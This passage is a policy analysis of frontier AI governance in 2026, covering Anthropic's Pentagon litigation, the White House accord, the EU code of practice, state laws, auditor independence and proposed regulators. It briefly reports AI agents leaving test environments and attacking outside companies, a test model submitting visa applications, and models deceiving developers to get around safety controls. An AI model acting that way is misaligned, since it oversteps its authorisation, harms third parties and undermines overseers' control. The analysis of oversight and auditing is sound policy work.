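On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

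For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may buy it. But in October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe. Contractors don't know whether the ban covers Claude-based tools that only indirectly support a defence contract, such as accounting software.

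### What a buyer can dictate when suppliers are few

The Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier. Lin's ruling did not require it to buy from Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It could also set the same terms for every vendor, and in January 2026 Hegseth had ordered that all its AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use". He told the company that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

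But the Pentagon could not make Anthropic agree, because the contract was worth little compared with the rest of the company's business. It was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, mostly because other customers would have to leave. The government's leverage came instead from threatening those customers, but Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order such a boycott.

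The government still wanted the technology. Court filings cite press reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos soon after its launch in April 2026. A buyer that needs the best cyber model in a given month may have only one or two suppliers to choose from, even if a dozen companies have models that can summarise documents.

The appeals court has strengthened the government's position, but its ruling could reduce the government's future choice of suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, on the court's reading, a software company could count as a risk because it can push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose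 restrictions conflict with what the government needs. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Some companies may accept any terms, while others may decide that government work isn't worth the risk, which would leave the next buyer with fewer offers to compare.

### Can a government regulate AI through its contracts?

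A government can use contracts to require things that no law requires, such as safety tests, incident reports or advance notice of a new model. It can do this quickly, as Hegseth did when he set his "any lawful use" policy in one memorandum, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. The terms can also be more precise than a law, and the government can change them at the next purchase.

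When many companies want public business, government can use contracts to set rules for much of the economy. From 1965, an executive order required federal contractors, which employed about a fifth of American workers, to follow rules against discrimination. But a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one, without Congress, and Trump revoked this one the day after he took office in 2025.

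Contract terms reach less far in frontier AI. They apply only to companies that choose to sell to the government, and usually only to the product they sell. Claude Gov shows that a developer can build a separate version for the government and leave its public model unchanged. Terms for a finished product also don't cover the models a company keeps for its own staff, unless the government negotiates for that too. A supplier that dislikes the terms can walk away, as Anthropic was prepared to do.

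Accountability is also weaker. Officials and companies negotiate in private, and the people affected by a contract usually cannot enforce it. The public learned the details of the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic because the talks broke down and the dispute went to court. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", few Americans would have known that a limit on surveillance had disappeared.

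The biggest problem is that the government is also a user. It has good reason to demand reliable products and protect its own data, since it suffers directly if either goes wrong, but much less reason to insist on limits that protect other people from the government. In the Pentagon's case, the customer pressed for fewer restrictions and the company defended the existing ones. Purchasing is therefore a useful way to secure tests, notice and data protection, particularly while there is no law. But limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons need to come from a legislature, because they have to bind the agency buying the AI.

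## How can governments and companies agree on rules and check that they are kept?

Contract terms bind only companies that sell to the government. To reach other developers, governments can seek voluntary pledges, use technical standards, supervise industry self-regulation or pass laws. Leading American AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the White House and must follow a few state laws, but no US law yet in force requires them to undergo an outside safety audit. Quantum computing has even fewer binding rules, although physicists can agree on how to measure much of what a quantum computer does.

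| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, sometimes with a government | The company or an auditor it hires | Bad publicity and pressure from officials |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts, many of them from companies | The company or a certifier it pays | Loss of a certificate, or of a contract that requires one |
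| Self-regulation under a public agency | An industry body, with the agency's approval | The body's own examiners | Fines or exclusion, with a right of appeal |
| Statute | A legislature, which may leave details to an agency or the companies | An agency, a prosecutor or auditors | Fines, court orders or a ban |

Many rules combine these arrangements. California, for example, makes large AI developers write their own safety plans and can fine them for lying about whether they follow the plans.

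### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should make sure that staff fix any problems.

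On 3 December, the White House set dates for these steps. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

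A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards, so the auditor may start work without knowing what to check the controls against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no common auditor and specifies no single test method. One auditor might plant signs of misbehaviour to see whether a company's monitoring detects them, while another might only confirm that staff followed a procedure, and both companies could then report a successful audit.

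The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies understood that they had to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing released by then gave the government's new AI task force a role in enforcing the accord.

The task force has since started some monitoring. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord. The defence official Emil Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's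 leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss any new rules at their first official meeting. Their deadline for settling how the government should handle AI is about 12 February 2027, nearly two weeks after the accord's last deadline.

Even so, the accord's controls apply while a company is still training a model, a stage that most laws barely reach. It also took far less time to agree than a statute would have. Its main gaps are that some developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese company, did not sign, and that the public has no way to tell whether a signatory has kept its word.

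### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it explains how to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

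Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

The safety chapter generally requires outside evaluators to test a model. A company can go without them if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule. The AI Office then has to judge whether the company searched properly and whether its own tests were good enough.

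### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

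| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
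| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws require a company to have a plan and to be honest about it, but they do not set a minimum level of safety for models. New York's original law went further, prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and requiring an annual audit. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026 and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. In return, the state gained an office that can write further rules and charge developers for its costs. That office could build expertise without waiting for another law.

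The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California. If breaking a rule saved it $5 million, the California fine alone would not deter it, even if officials were certain to find out. The maximum EU fine would deter it if it thought its chance of paying was more than 1 in 120. Bad publicity would also hurt the company in both places, but only if someone discovered the breach.

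California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow as well. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that it covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover more incidents like the recent ones in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked outside companies. However, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, even if no one is injured. Whether an escape must be reported could therefore depend on whether the model deceived its developer, which may be hard to establish.

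In November 2026, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended much stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists standards written by the state, independent testing throughout training and use, and state power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design more capable AI. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations.

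State laws can affect developers across the country because anyone can read the documents that these laws require companies to publish. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). But the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The text the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other and does not let payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no copies.

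The audit mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could do well by following it. The company also redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials might therefore know that an auditor had found a fault but not have enough detail to judge whether it was serious.

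California has started by regulating the auditors. Under one of two laws Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past year. The other law creates a voluntary category of state-approved "independent verification organisations". Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December.

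Neither law requires developers to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to pay for an audit, but it may also tempt them to look for a lenient auditor.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom's experts suggested that state officials assign the auditors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008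 financial crisis, whose fees came from the issuers of the investments they rated.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea of assigning auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how, for a randomly chosen group of factories, the state's regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much assignment alone would achieve.

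Repeating the measurements is the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy for AI. An inspector there could return to the same chimney with the same type of instrument. Nguyen and colleagues stress that AI has no settled science of assessment, and that a certificate based on a single test soon goes out of date as a model changes. They would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring.

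A government could keep auditors honest by repeating only some of their tests. Suppose an audit makes 50 testable claims, and five are wrong. If public experts checked 10 claims at random, they would have a 69% chance of finding at least one error. They would need access to the model and enough skill to tell a false claim from a reasonable difference in method. Paying auditors from public funds removes one source of bias, but the government still needs people who can do these checks to notice poor work.

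### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

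Hassabis argues that only substantial industry funding would attract the best experts and pay for the computing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so CAISSI's entire $10 million budget would pay for only ten. The proposal also has unusual political support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful, and that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

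The main objection is that FINRA does not regulate on its own authority. Securities law requires brokers to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals. Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, electricity networks and horse racing. According to Thomas, American constitutional law does not let a private body's rules take effect without government approval. A voluntary AI body could therefore test models for willing companies but could not stop a developer that ignored the results.

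Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan to put such a body under the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise self-regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security arrangements to evaluate models for cyber or biological dangers. He would build the supervising agency around CAISSI and have Congress authorize it to write a rule itself if the industry body failed to. The industry body would then do most of the testing, but the agency would still need enough experts to judge whether a rule is good or just convenient for the industry.

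Thomas also suggests a board with more independent members than industry members, and funding from a charge on compute providers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money. Capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year. A charge of 0.01% of that would raise about $100 million, ten times CAISSI's budget.

FINRA's record is mixed, even though the SEC oversees it. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but according to Kahn, an economic consultancy found that it had not applied the label to any firm in the first year. The consultancy identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. It advises law firms on securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding fault. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

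Nguyen and colleagues would separate the tasks that Hassabis's proposal combines. Only money from outside the industry would fund decisions about what counts as safe. AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after an unwelcome result.

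### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Transformer compared them in early December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
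| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models harm others in ways they did not intend |

The MONITOR Act would give the public the clearest protection before release, but if approval took three months because the regulator had too few testers, companies would press it to approve models faster or with less testing. The SAFE AI Act deals better with models that companies keep for internal use, because evaluators on site could see them. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about 14-fold at the pace UK AISI estimated in February.

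The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator block a model even if the regulator had no binding standards to apply. The regulator could then respond to new dangers, but companies would find its decisions harder to predict or challenge. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors that developers hire, according to DLA Piper.

None of these proposals is law, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Unless that changes, the state laws and the accord will remain the main American rules for how companies manage the risks of frontier models.

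### Standards and principles for quantum technology

In AI, a company can already be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Certification shows that the company has procedures, not that a particular model is safe. Standards for quantum computers could be more specific, because error rates and operating speeds are physical quantities.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on quantum technologies in 2024. Much of the early work concerns terminology and measurement methods. Standards for quantum key distribution are more developed because the European body ETSI has worked on them since 2008 and companies already sell the equipment.

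Agreed terms would help buyers immediately. Two companies could each advertise 50 logical qubits even though one company's qubits failed a hundred times as often as the other's. A useful standard would require both to state the error rate per operation, how long the test lasted and whether they had discarded any failed runs.

National measurement institutes, such as NIST in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and PTB in Germany, can develop the tests behind such a standard. They do quantum research but do not sell quantum computers. In 2025 the institutes of the G7 countries and Australia began working together on quantum measurement through a programme called NMI-Q. If several institutes test the same device and get the same answer, a buyer in any of those countries can trust the method. But the institutes usually cannot punish a company for an exaggerated claim.

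Quantum technology also has general principles that are not enforced. The World Economic Forum published principles for quantum computing in 2022, including transparency, accountability and wide access to hardware. The G7 leaders agreed a "common vision" for quantum technologies in 2025. Neither document names anyone to check compliance or sets a penalty, and a commitment to "the common good" would be hard to audit.

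A narrower promise would be easier to check. Developers could agree to tell their governments before they run a quantum computer with more than a set number of logical qubits below a set error rate. This would give officials some warning of a computer that could break encryption. In 2026, AI companies warned the US government about weaknesses in encryption, but no agreement required them to.

The main binding rules written specifically for quantum computers are export controls, and they already depend on good measurement. US rules from 2024 cover a machine with 34 qubits only if it makes no more than about one error in 10,000 two-qubit operations. This error threshold rises with the number of qubits, and the rules cover any machine with 2,000 or more qubits, whatever its error rate. A company and a customs official who measured errors differently could disagree about whether the same computer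 needed a licence.

### Industry's influence and government's discretion

Companies have to help write the rules for frontier AI because they know most about building and testing the models. Officials working alone might require a test that does not work, or miss a danger that engineers see every day. Some companies' leaders also support regulation. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing before release and a body that can restrict dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

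Existing developers could set the terms in their own favour, for example by backing tests that suit their models or a membership threshold that burdens new competitors. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that a growing share of the witnesses who testify to Congress about AI comes from industry, though this does not show that legislators follow their advice.

California offers some evidence on that point. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the compromise he signed a year later, contained neither measure. The outcome is consistent with strong industry influence but does not prove it, since a governor can have other reasons for a veto. After AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026, Newsom asked for advice on both measures,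 so public alarm can outweigh the industry's objections.

Other critics worry more about how officials will use broad powers. In June 2026, export controls shut down two AI models without a published standard. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish the federal framework for reviewing frontier models. Unless it is published, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are treating companies equally.

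Published criteria would help prevent companies from setting the terms and officials from acting arbitrarily, because outsiders could see when a rule favoured a large developer and when an official departed from it. Giving either side more power would not solve both problems. An emergency power needs a further limit, as officials may have to act before they can explain themselves. A law could let them suspend a model at once, but end the suspension after two weeks unless they showed a court evidence that the danger was real. The court could hear secret evidence in private, with help from technical experts who worked for neither the agency nor the developer.
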